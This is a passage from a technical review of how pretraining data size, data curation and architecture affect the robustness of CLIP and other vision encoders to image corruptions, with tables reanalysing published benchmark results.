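|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, with AugReg | 79.2% | 38.0% | 28.0% | 56.0% | +5.2 |
| ImageNet-21K | 81.8% | 47.3% | 35.8% | 58.3% | +1.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 84.5% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 66.5% | +3.4 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.3% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 62.6% | −2.5 |
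| CLIP, LAION-2B (about 2 billion pairs) | 85.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% | 63.0% | −2.6 |

A model pretrained on LAION-2B does 12.0 points better on ImageNet-R than one pretrained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg, but 3.5 points worse on ImageNet-C. The models differ by only 1 point on clean images, so a difference in general accuracy cannot explain the reversal. The contrast between natural shifts and corruptions therefore holds even when the models are much more closely matched than the RoZ pairs.

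Hwang and colleagues attribute the ImageNet-C result to AugReg, which exposes the network to several of the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. The ImageNet-21K model's score without AugReg supports this explanation. It is 58.3%, 8.2 points lower than with AugReg, and this difference is more than twice LAION-2B's deficit. Without AugReg, the model with labelled pretraining scores lower than both CLIP models on ImageNet-C as well as on ImageNet-R.

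Direct exposure to brightness and contrast changes cannot explain the whole gain, however. The supervised ViT-B/16 in RoZ, a similar model, scores 78.2% on brightness and 55.7% on contrast, and raising both to 100% would add only 4.4 points to its average over the 15 corruption types. AugReg must therefore have helped with other corruptions too. Outside ImageNet-C, it also raised accuracy by 9.5 points on ImageNet-R and 7.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The models may differ in other training details, so these figures may be imperfect estimates of AugReg's effect.

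A fair test of image-text pretraining should therefore compare models with similar augmentation. The ImageNet-21K model without AugReg is the closest match to CLIP, whose original training used only random crops, although fine-tuning may have added other augmentations. LAION-2B beats that model by 21.5 points on ImageNet-R, but by only 4.7 on ImageNet-C and 3.7 on clean images. If corruption cut both models' odds of a correct answer by the same factor, LAION-2B would score 64.7% on ImageNet-C, slightly more than its actual 63.0%. On this evidence, its gain on corruptions is no larger than its higher clean accuracy would predict.

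The supervised ViT-B/16 in RoZ has a clean accuracy of 84.2%, which suggests pretraining on a larger labelled collection such as ImageNet-21K. Training with AugReg is less likely, because the model retains 71.4% of its accuracy on ImageNet-C, almost the same as Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-21K model without AugReg (71.3%) and well below the one with it (78.7%). Larger input images could explain its higher clean accuracy. Extra labelled pretraining is therefore a likely confounder in that RoZ pair, while strong augmentation is a proven concern mainly for Hwang and colleagues' comparison. The scores above cover only ViT-B/16, so they can't help identify how the supervised ViT-B/32 was trained.

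Fine-tuning also partly tests whether zero-shot classification itself causes CLIP's low scores. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 68.4% on clean images and 43.9% on ImageNet-C as a zero-shot model in RoZ, and 85.3% and 62.6% after fine-tuning in Hwang and colleagues' data. Much of the zero-shot deficit on corruptions therefore disappears when the model learns ImageNet's labels, although its accuracy on ImageNet-R falls from 77.8% to 65.9%. Its effective robustness on corruptions also drops, from about +12 points to roughly zero after allowing for the different corruption averages. The trend line is high at this level of accuracy because several of the strongest standard models used to fit it were also trained with heavy augmentation.

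Full fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the classifier, so a resulting change in corruption robustness could come from either. One could separate their effects by freezing the zero-shot encoder, training only a new classifier on clean ImageNet images, and testing on ImageNet-C.

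## Comparisons across pretraining data sizes

CLIP encoders trained on more image-text pairs make fewer errors on both corrupted and clean images, and the two improvements are close to proportional. So there is only weak evidence that more data makes an encoder specifically more resistant to corruption.

### Corruption error at three data sizes

Hwang and colleagues tested CLIP encoders as zero-shot classifiers in addition to their fine-tuned models. Three of these encoders use a ViT-B/32 image encoder and were pretrained on LAION datasets of different sizes. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies. The final column gives the factor by which corruption divides the odds of a correct answer.

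| Training pairs | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C | Corruption error | Retention | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 52.5% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 400 million | 59.6% | 70.8% | 46.4% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 2 billion | 66.6% | 76.4% | 53.7% | 41.6% | 58.4% | 0.62 | 2.8 |

Between the smallest and the largest collection, corruption error falls by 14.3 points and clean error by 14.1. How much of the corruption gain would be expected from the clean gain alone depends on the baseline. If the 2-billion-pair encoder kept the same fraction of its clean accuracy under corruption as the smallest one, it would score 34.6% on ImageNet-C, about half of the gain. If corruption divided its odds of a correct prediction by the same factor as for the smallest encoder, it would score 40.4%, or 13.1 of the 14.3 points. The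 trend through all of Taori and colleagues' standard models has a steeper slope and predicts 46.3%, more than the encoder achieves.

Constant retention is the least suitable of these baselines because retention also rises with clean accuracy among ordinary supervised models. The rise from 0.52 to 0.62 is therefore not evidence of special resistance to noise or blur. The odds factor is better evidence, and it hardly changes, which suggests a general improvement.

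The other test sets fit this reading. From 100 million to 2 billion pairs, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 1.8 on clean images, 1.7 on ImageNet-V2, 1.8 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 1.9 on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, and 2.1 on ImageNet-A. The gain on corruptions is within the range of gains on natural shifts. Ramanujan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in LAION data left the trend on two natural shifts unchanged, and the same seems to hold for ImageNet-C.

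### Differences between the three encoders

Hwang and colleagues downloaded the three encoders from the OpenCLIP library. The encoders share an architecture, but different groups trained them in different ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining data size.

The smallest collection is a filtered subset of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, rather than a random sample. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) built it for *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* to stop CLIP from learning to read the words printed in pictures instead of recognising what the pictures show. They removed every image in which a text detector found writing, then kept only pairs with high CLIP similarity and aesthetics scores, and removed near-duplicates. About 107 million pairs remained.

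That selection affects accuracy. In a separate experiment with 12 million pairs, Lin and colleagues trained one ViT-B encoder on a random sample of LAION-2B and another on pairs whose images contained no text. The first reached 31.4% on ImageNet and the second 37.0%. An encoder trained on 100 million random pairs would therefore probably have scored below 52.5%, so the table may understate the effect of data size at its lower end. Lin and colleagues do not state how many pairs their final encoder processed during training, and that number could have raised or lowered its score.

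For the encoder in the middle row, Hwang and colleagues give a clean accuracy of 59.6% in one table and 60.2% in another, apparently because they swapped the encoder with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Using the higher figure would lower its retention only from 0.589 to 0.583. More seriously, both figures are about 3 points too low. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports 62.9% for the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and 63.4% for OpenAI's.

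The likely cause is a software setting for the activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer. OpenAI's encoders and this LAION-400M encoder use QuickGELU, a fast approximation of the standard function that the LAION-2B encoder uses. Running an encoder trained with QuickGELU on the standard function lowers its accuracy somewhat. The ViT-B/16 results support this explanation. Hwang and colleagues report scores within 0.1 points of Cherti and colleagues' for the two LAION encoders of that size, but a score 4 points lower for OpenAI's.

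The error probably affects ImageNet-C too. Hwang and colleagues report 35.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, while Wang and colleagues measured 40.3% in the RoZ benchmark. If the LAION-400M encoder's reported score is also too low by a similar amount, the true score is closer to 39%, and most of the apparent gain between 400 million and 2 billion pairs disappears.

The ViT-B/16 pair, which seems free of this problem, gives a better estimate of that step:

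| Training pairs, ViT-B/16 | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Retention | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 67.1% | 77.9% | 40.2% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 2 billion | 70.2% | 80.6% | 43.0% | 0.61 | 3.1 |

For this pair, training on about five times as much data lowers corruption error by 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for the ViT-B/32 pair. With a constant odds factor, the reduction would have been 3.5 points. The model trained on the larger dataset is a better classifier, but it does not lose less accuracy to corruption.

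### LAION-400M and LAION-2B as two sizes of one distribution

A comparison of data sizes is only meaningful if the larger collection contains the same kinds of images as the smaller one. LAION built LAION-400M and LAION-2B in separate runs of the same procedure, and the smaller is not a subset of the larger. Each run took image links and their texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the pairs whose image and text OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored as sufficiently similar.

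Cherti and colleagues tested whether LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain equivalent data. They trained one ViT-B/32 on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B and another on LAION-400M. The models scored 63.56% and 63.37% on ImageNet, a smaller gap than between two LAION-400M training runs with identical settings (63.28% and 63.67%). The researchers concluded that LAION-400M can serve as a smaller sample of the same distribution.

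The check used only one architecture and clean images. Two collections could give equal clean accuracy and still differ in the share of blurred or heavily compressed pictures. A large difference is unlikely because the same filter selected both from the same archive, but a test on ImageNet-C would be more direct. The result also does not apply to the 107 million pairs that Lin and colleagues selected, which are not a representative sample of LAION-2B.

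Training length also differs. Cherti and colleagues measure it in samples seen, which is the number of image-text pairs a model processes, counting repeats. Their LAION-400M encoders processed 13 billion samples, or 32 passes through the data. The LAION-2B ViT-B/32 that Hwang and colleagues tested appears to be the one Cherti and colleagues trained on 34 billion samples, or about 15 passes. The scores the two papers report on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ by at most 0.1 points.

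Cherti and colleagues varied both factors to separate them. The next table gives the average zero-shot accuracy of their ViT-B/32 encoders on VTAB+, a set of 35 classification tasks that does not include ImageNet-C. LAION-80M is a subset of LAION-400M.

| Samples seen | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| 13 billion | 42.3% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
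| 34 billion | 42.1% | 46.4% | 50.7% |

The larger collection brings no benefit over LAION-400M after training on 13 billion samples, but it brings 4.3 points after 34 billion. Longer training on LAION-400M adds only 0.2 points. An encoder of this size therefore needs both more data and more training to improve, and a comparison made only at 13 billion samples would have suggested that data beyond 400 million pairs were useless.

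Training the LAION-400M encoder for 34 billion samples would hardly have helped it on these tasks, so the unequal training length probably explains little of the difference between it and the LAION-2B encoder. This grid does not test whether the same holds for corrupted images.

Cherti and colleagues also fitted power laws of the form $E = \beta C^{\alpha}$, where E is the error and C the total training computation. For encoders trained on LAION, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on the average of five natural shifts, so ten times the computation cuts error by about 22% on ImageNet and 26% on the shift average. Error fell faster for OpenAI's encoders, with exponents of −0.16 and −0.24. These laws combine the effects of model size, data and training length, so they don't isolate the effect of data, and they don't cover corruptions.

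### A combined score for 36 models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered a much wider range of data sizes, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They took 36 existing models, including supervised classifiers, CLIP and SigLIP encoders, and DINOv2 models. They tested each on six categories of altered images:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
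- semi-transparent geometric masks modelled on those of a CAPTCHA service
- a second, more varied set of geometric masks
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on artificial backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, with the 15 standard corruptions and the four development ones
- ImageNet-R

Zimmerli and colleagues call all of these attacks, although nobody chose the changes to fool a particular model. Their measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of initially correct predictions that the change overturns:

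$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{images correct before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{images correct before the change}}$$

For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R they used an approximation that needs only the two accuracies:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \text{retention}$$

The approximation can differ from the true rate. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and blur makes 30 of those 80 predictions wrong but corrects 5 of the 20 errors. The true rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. Accuracy on the blurred images is 55%, so the approximation gives (80 − 55)/80, or 31.3%. On 19 changes for which Zimmerli and colleagues could calculate both, the approximation was 3.1 percentage points too low on average.

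They averaged the six categories for each model and fitted a line, with x as the number of training images:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = -3.16\,\log_{10}(x) + 55.53$$

Each tenfold increase in data is therefore associated with a 3.16-point reduction in the average rate. The line predicts an average rate of 36.3% for 1.2 million images and 22.9% for 22 billion, a modest improvement for 18,000 times as much data.

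Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59. Part of the improvement credited to data could thus come from the number of parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate the two by fitting both at once:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = -0.46\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{data}}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(x_{\text{model}}) + 137.67$$

The coefficient for data shrinks by 85%. In this collection, a model with ten times the training data has on average about 1.6 times the parameters, and the larger model size accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.16 points. Before fitting, Zimmerli and colleagues converted the two sizes into uncorrelated combinations called principal components. But if the fit keeps both components, the result is the same as in an ordinary regression on the two sizes. Even after the conversion, the collection still lacks the cases that would best separate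 the effects, such as very large models trained on little data.

### Results on ImageNet-C alone

The trend differs sharply between the categories in the average. A line fitted only to the 36 published ImageNet-C results has a slope of −0.73 points per tenfold increase in data, and data size explains about 1% of the variation between models. For ImageNet-R, the slope is −11.3 points and data size explains 73%. ImageNet-R therefore contributes 1.9 of the 3.16 points in the combined fit, and ImageNet-C contributes 0.1.

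Zimmerli and colleagues also noticed that the trend was much steeper for ImageNet-R. They suggest that large training sets contain drawings and other renditions but few pictures with noise, blur and similar damage. That is plausible, though they did not examine the contents of any training set in their experiment.

The next table gives results for some of the models. Corruption accuracy can be calculated from clean accuracy and the ASR. The classifiers for DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet labels, while the CLIP and SigLIP encoders are zero-shot.

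| Model | Training images | Parameters | Clean | ASR, ImageNet-C | Corruption accuracy | ASR, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 80.0% | 39.3% | 48.6% | 56.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 23 million | 80.9% | 28.3% | 58.0% | 40.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 142 million | 87 million | 84.4% | 19.3% | 68.1% | 30.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 142 million | 306 million | 86.2% | 11.4% | 76.4% | 19.4% |
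| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 86.7% | 9.6% | 78.4% | 17.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million | 151 million | 59.6% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 26.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 413 million | 151 million | 59.4% | 38.4% | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 2 billion | 151 million | 63.7% | 37.5% | 39.8% | 19.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 400 million | 428 million | 70.8% | 24.8% | 53.2% | 11.0% |
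| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion | 986 million | 81.3% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 203 million | 73.2% | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.0% |
| SigLIP 2-B | 22 billion | 375 million | 69.2% | 32.5% | 46.7% | 8.8% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 22 billion | 878 million | 80.8% | 23.8% | 61.6% | 5.1% |
| SigLIP 2-SO400M | 22 billion | 1.1 billion | 74.1% | 16.7% | 61.7% | 4.0% |

SigLIP-B was trained on 55 times as many images as OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Its ASR is less than a third of ViT-B/32's on ImageNet-R, but 2 points higher on ImageNet-C. It still classifies more corrupted images correctly because it is much more accurate on uncorrupted images.

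The four DINOv2 models learned from the same 142 million images, but their ASR on ImageNet-C falls from 28.3% to 9.6% as the number of parameters grows fiftyfold, so ASR can fall substantially without more data. OpenAI's two CLIP encoders show a similar pattern. Both trained on the same image-text pairs, and the ViT-L/14 has an ASR almost 11 points lower than the ViT-B/32.

The two LAION encoders provide a second measurement of the step from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, this time with the LAION-400M encoder listed under its correct QuickGELU setting. Corruption accuracy rises by 3.2 points and clean accuracy by 4.3. The ASR falls by 0.9 points on average and by 0.5 to 1.3 points at each of the five severities. Retention therefore rises only slightly, from 0.616 to 0.625, much less than Hwang and colleagues' ViT-B/32 results imply for this step.

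The SigLIP models illustrate a weakness of the ASR. SigLIP 2-SO400M's ASR is 7 points lower than SigLIP-SO400M's, which makes it look far more robust, yet the two models classify almost the same share of corrupted images correctly. Their ASRs differ because their clean accuracy differs. Zimmerli and colleagues used a single prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, which may have suited one model better than the other.

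When data size and model size are fitted together to the ImageNet-C results, ten times the parameters is associated with an ASR 13.5 points lower, and ten times the data with one 2.2 points higher. The standard error of the data estimate is 1.5 points, so the increase could easily be chance. The fit also doesn't show that more data does harm, because the models with the most data are mostly zero-shot encoders with modest clean accuracy, and their parameter counts include the text encoder, which never processes the corrupted image. CLIP's ViT-B/32, for example, counts as 151 million parameters, while an ordinary classifier with the same type of image encoder has 88 million.

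### Obstacles to a scaling law for corruptions

A scaling law should predict the error at sizes nobody has tried. Three points are too few for that, even if one ignores the differences between the encoders. Each of the following curves passes exactly through Hwang and colleagues' corruption errors for the smallest and largest LAION collections:

| Assumed curve | Error predicted at 400 million pairs (reported: 64.9%) | Error predicted at 23 billion pairs |
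|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the logarithm of data size | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| Power law falling towards zero | 66.1% | 49.5% |
| Power law falling towards a floor of 50% | 64.7% | 54.0% |

The curve with a floor comes closest to the middle point, but its third parameter lets it fit almost any three points, and the 50% floor is arbitrary. If the middle encoder's true error is nearer 61%, as the QuickGELU problem suggests, none of the three curves fits it. The curves differ by more than 6 percentage points when extrapolated to a dataset ten times larger, where the practical question is whether more data still helps.

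Thirty-six models are enough to fit a slope, but the slope depends on how the models are grouped. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted models trained on web-crawled datasets separately from the rest, the slope of their combined score steepened from −3.16 to about −4.4 in both groups, and the web-trained models scored about 7 points worse at the same data size. Neither slope measures the effect of giving one encoder more data, because architecture, training method, image resolution and classifier type also change with the dataset.

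The effects of dataset size and source are hard to separate. Hwang and colleagues tested two CLIP ResNet-50s trained on small datasets of similar size, Conceptual Captions with 12 million pairs and YFCC with 15 million. The Conceptual Captions model scores 44.6% on ImageNet-R and the YFCC model scores 22.2%, but on ImageNet-C they score 10.1% and 10.0%. OpenAI's ResNet-50, trained on 400 million pairs, scores 25.6% on ImageNet-C. Plotting the three models' accuracy against data size would give a smooth-looking curve for corruptions and a jagged one for renditions, although their training data came from three different sources.

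Most of the training runs needed for a better test already exist. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 encoders on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs, each for three lengths of training, and said they would release the models. They noted that scaling laws for robustness would have to control for the higher accuracy of larger models, and left this to later work. Scoring those 27 encoders on ImageNet-C, with the correct activation function and one set of prompts, would show whether the odds factor stays constant as the data grows. Each comparison would change only one variable, though three data sizes would be too few to determine the shape of a curve.

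## Comparisons across data curation methods

CLIP encoders trained on more carefully chosen image-text pairs tend to make fewer errors on corrupted images, even when the datasets are similar in size. Their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicts most of this gain. Quality filters might also make encoders less robust to noise, blur and compression by removing images with these flaws from the training data, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

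### Four ways to choose image-text pairs

The text attached to a picture in raw web data often has little to do with it. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or an image file under 5 KB, removed duplicates, and then discarded every pair whose image and text had a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. LAION keeps only 10% of the crawled data, according to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, 2024).

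CommonPool is a largely unfiltered collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. *DataComp* (2023) introduced it as part of a benchmark for data selection, in which researchers filter the pool and then train an encoder with a fixed recipe on a fixed number of samples. One standard filter scores every pair with a CLIP ViT-L/14 and keeps the 30% with the highest image-text similarity. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that the pool's makers had already removed exact duplicates, images that overlapped with test sets, and unsafe content.

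MetaCLIP selects by text alone. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to reconstruct OpenAI's method from its brief published description. They compiled 500,000 words, phrases and titles from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, and kept pairs whose text contained at least one of these entries. Just 16,000 entries accounted for 94.5% of the matches, so they then balanced the concepts. If $n_e$ texts match entry e and t is the cap, a pair survives with probability

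$$P(\text{keep}) = 1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over all the entries in its text. With t = 20,000, a caption that matches only "photo", which occurs in 54 million texts, has a 0.04% chance of surviving. A caption that also contains an entry with fewer than 20,000 matches is certain to survive. This reduced 1.6 billion matched pairs to 400 million. A ViT-B/32 trained on the balanced set reached 65.5% on ImageNet, compared with 61.9% for one trained on all 1.6 billion, although both processed 12.8 billion samples.

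The last method trains a network to filter the data. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned it on two captioned photo collections and on ImageNet's training images, with prompts as captions. They scored all of CommonPool with this network and kept the top 15%, about 1.9 billion pairs, as DFN-2B. Encoders trained on DFN-2B do not learn from ImageNet's labels directly, but those labels influenced the selection of their training data. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning the filter raised the resulting encoder's accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet, 3.2 on natural shifts and only 0.4 on a varied set of other tasks. The main corruption benchmarks consist of altered ImageNet photographs, so fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet may also favour DFN-2B on those benchmarks.

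### Results on 3D corruptions

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested encoders trained on all these datasets on 3D Common Corruptions. This benchmark alters ImageNet validation images using the scene's geometry, so that fog, for example, gets denser with distance. Tu and colleagues used six types of corruption: fog, flash, two kinds of motion blur, and focus that is too near or too far. These don't include noise or compression, so the results cover only part of what ImageNet-C tests.

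The next table gives their average corruption accuracy at severity 5, the strongest level. The "classification" column is each encoder's average accuracy on ImageNet and six natural shifts. The last two columns are calculated from these figures. One is corruption accuracy divided by classification accuracy, and the other is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fall from classification to corruption.

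| Image encoder | Training data | Classification | 3D corruptions | Ratio | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 32% | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| | MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 35% | 0.52 | 3.8 |
| | LAION-2B | 64% | 34% | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| | DFN-2B | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 3.5 |
| | CommonPool-L, unfiltered | 43% | 19% | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| | CommonPool-L, CLIP-filtered | 53% | 26% | 0.49 | 3.2 |
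| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 38% | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| | MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 45% | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| | LAION-2B | 72% | 42% | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| | DFN-2B | 78% | 50% | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| | CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 43% | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| | CommonPool-XL, CLIP-filtered | 75% | 46% | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-2B | 64% | 35% | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| | LAION-Aesthetic | 65% | 33% | 0.51 | 3.8 |

Tu and colleagues label the LAION-400M and LAION-2B encoders as trained without data filtering. This is misleading because LAION's similarity filter removed about nine tenths of the crawl. A comparison of LAION with MetaCLIP or DFN-2B is therefore between two curation methods, and only the CommonPool pairs compare a CLIP filter with no filter.

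Those encoder pairs are also the best controlled, because the benchmark fixes the training recipe. In the ViT-B/16 pair, both encoders processed 1.28 billion samples. One trained on the whole pool about once, and the other trained on the best 384 million image-text pairs about three times each. Filtering raised accuracy on 3D corruptions by 7 points at this scale and by 3 points at the larger one.

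Curation raises the ratio in most of these comparisons, so it seems to help with corruptions beyond raising accuracy in general. DFN-2B has the highest ratio for both transformers, 0.04 above LAION-2B for ViT-B/16 and 0.06 above for ViT-L/14. The CLIP filter adds 0.05 on the smaller CommonPool and 0.02 on the larger. MetaCLIP matches LAION-400M for ViT-B/16 and is 0.03 higher for ViT-L/14. The published accuracies are rounded to whole points, which can move each ratio by about 0.01.

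But this ratio, like retention, tends to rise as models become more accurate. Measured by the odds factor, DFN-2B is no better than LAION-2B, and MetaCLIP is worse than LAION-400M. Applying the CLIP filter to CommonPool barely changes the odds factor.

MetaCLIP's poor result comes partly from the choice of baseline, an average over seven classification test sets, six of which are natural shifts. In Xu and colleagues' tests with ViT-L/14, MetaCLIP beat LAION-400M by 19.9 points on ImageNet-A and 9.5 on ObjectNet, but by only about 4 on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The corrupted pictures are altered ImageNet photographs, so accuracy on the unaltered originals is a better baseline. The next table uses the clean accuracies from the MetaCLIP and DFN-2B papers to predict accuracy on 3D corruptions, assuming that corruption divides the odds of a correct classification by the same factor as for the LAION-400M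 encoder of the same size.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Predicted on 3D corruptions | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-400M, ViT-B/16 | 70.8% | 36% | 35% |
| MetaCLIP-400M, ViT-L/14 | 76.2% | 42% | 45% |
| DFN-2B, ViT-L/14 | 81.4% | 50% | 50% |

DFN-2B leads LAION-400M by 12 points, exactly as its higher clean accuracy predicts. MetaCLIP scores 1 point below its predicted value with the smaller encoder and 3 points above it with the larger. MetaCLIP's large gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet came without a comparable gain on corruptions.

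### Convolutional encoders and transformers

Tu and colleagues also found that convolutional encoders resist 3D corruptions better than Vision Transformers. They used only LAION-trained encoders to keep the data source constant. For each corruption and severity, they plotted corruption accuracy against clean accuracy and fitted one line to the convolutional networks and another to the transformers. The convolutional line was steeper in every case, and the gap widened with severity, especially for fog and for blur from movement towards or away from the camera.

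They express the gap as $\tan(\Delta_S)$. If $\Delta_S$ is the angle between the two lines, as the notation suggests, and the lines have slopes $m_C$ and $m_V$, then

$$\tan(\Delta_S)=\frac{m_C-m_V}{1+m_C\,m_V}$$

Slopes of 1.2 and 1.0, for example, give a value of 0.09. A steeper line means that corruption accuracy rises faster with clean accuracy, not that the model is more robust. Suppose the convolutional line is $1.2x-44$ and the transformer line is $x-30$, where x is the clean accuracy in per cent. At 60% clean accuracy, the convolutional network scores 28% on corruptions and the transformer 30%, while at 80% they score 52% and 50%. The lines cross at 70%, so one cannot tell from the slopes alone which architecture is better for a given encoder.

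Models with equal classification accuracy can differ little in corruption robustness. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 both average 64% on classification after training on LAION-2B, and they score 35% and 34% on 3D corruptions.

The finding seems to contradict the RoZ results on ImageNet-C, where OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was 8 points more accurate than its ResNet-101 at almost the same clean accuracy. But this test included only LAION-trained encoders, which excluded OpenAI's ResNets, and it used different corruptions. "Convolutional" also covers designs as different as the original ResNet and ConvNeXt, which borrows several features from transformers. Training recipes varied too, and Tu and colleagues note that four of the ConvNeXt encoders were trained with much milder cropping than usual, which hurt their ability to match images with captions. The slopes therefore do not isolate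 the effect of convolution.

### Four ViT-L/14 encoders on ImageNet-C

Zimmerli and colleagues, who found that losses on ImageNet-C barely changed with data size across 36 models, also compared four large CLIP encoders in detail. Two are MetaCLIP models, one trained on the 400 million pairs described above and the other on 2.5 billion pairs from all of Common Crawl, with the cap raised to 170,000 per entry. The third was trained on DFN-2B. The fourth, EVA02, was trained on 1.6 billion pairs from LAION-2B and 400 million from COYO-700M, another web collection.

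The scores are attack success rates, the share of correct predictions that the change overturns, so lower is better.

| Test | MetaCLIP-400M | MetaCLIP, full Common Crawl | DFN-2B | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 10.4% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Severity 2 | 18.7% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Severity 3 | 25.8% | 22.0% | 19.3% | 13.2% |
| Severity 4 | 37.9% | 32.4% | 28.7% | 19.4% |
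| Severity 5 | 51.6% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 29.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

At severity 1, the four encoders differ by at most 5 percentage points in the share of predictions they lose. At severity 5, the range is 22 points, from 29.6% for EVA02 to 51.6% for MetaCLIP-400M. Chance is an unlikely explanation because each severity used a random sample of 100,000 images. Zimmerli and colleagues describe this as a difference that grows with severity. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio hardly changes. EVA02 loses 52% as many predictions as MetaCLIP-400M at severity 1 and 57% as many at severity 5, so its advantage is not limited to severe corruption.

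The ranking of encoders also differs between corruptions and natural shifts. DFN-2B loses fewer predictions than the larger MetaCLIP encoder at every severity of ImageNet-C, but slightly more on ImageNet-R.

Clean accuracy again explains much of the difference among the first three encoders. Their developers report ImageNet accuracies of 76.2%, 79.2% and 81.4%. Multiplying each by the share of predictions that survive corruption gives about 37%, 43% and 48% accuracy at severity 5. If corruption divided the odds of a correct prediction by the same factor for all three, the two better encoders would score 41% and 44%, so clean accuracy accounts for roughly two thirds of their lead over MetaCLIP-400M. The estimate is rough because Zimmerli and colleagues used a single prompt per class, while the published clean accuracies used other prompt sets.

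The two MetaCLIP encoders offer the most controlled comparison. Xu and colleagues trained both with the same recipe on 12.8 billion samples, so only the size and balance of the data should differ. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude from the larger one that "scale without quality control" brings little benefit. But both datasets went through the same text matching and balancing, and a drop from 51.6% to 45.5% at severity 5 is not negligible.

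A software problem may also affect this pair. Zimmerli and colleagues list the 400-million-pair encoder with QuickGELU, the activation function that caused trouble in the size comparisons, and the larger encoder without it. Xu and colleagues strictly followed OpenAI's training set-up, so the larger encoder may need QuickGELU too. If it does, its true results are probably better than the table shows.

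EVA02's lead is harder to attribute to data. Zimmerli and colleagues call the four architectures identical and credit EVA02's results to its mix of good datasets from several sources. But EVA02 has its own transformer design, and its image encoder was pretrained before image-text training began. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) explains that EVA-CLIP models start this training from EVA representations. EVA pretraining teaches the network to predict the features of hidden parts of an image, which could well help it cope with missing or damaged detail. The other three encoders did not go through this stage.

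Nguyen and colleagues found that training on mixed sources gave less robustness than training on the best source alone, which also counts against the multi-source explanation. They tested only natural shifts, so the finding may not hold for corruptions. The comparison lacks an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, the source of four fifths of EVA02's data. Without that control, the 12-point gap between EVA02 and DFN-2B at severity 5 could come from the pretraining, the architecture or the data.

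### Do quality filters remove degraded images?

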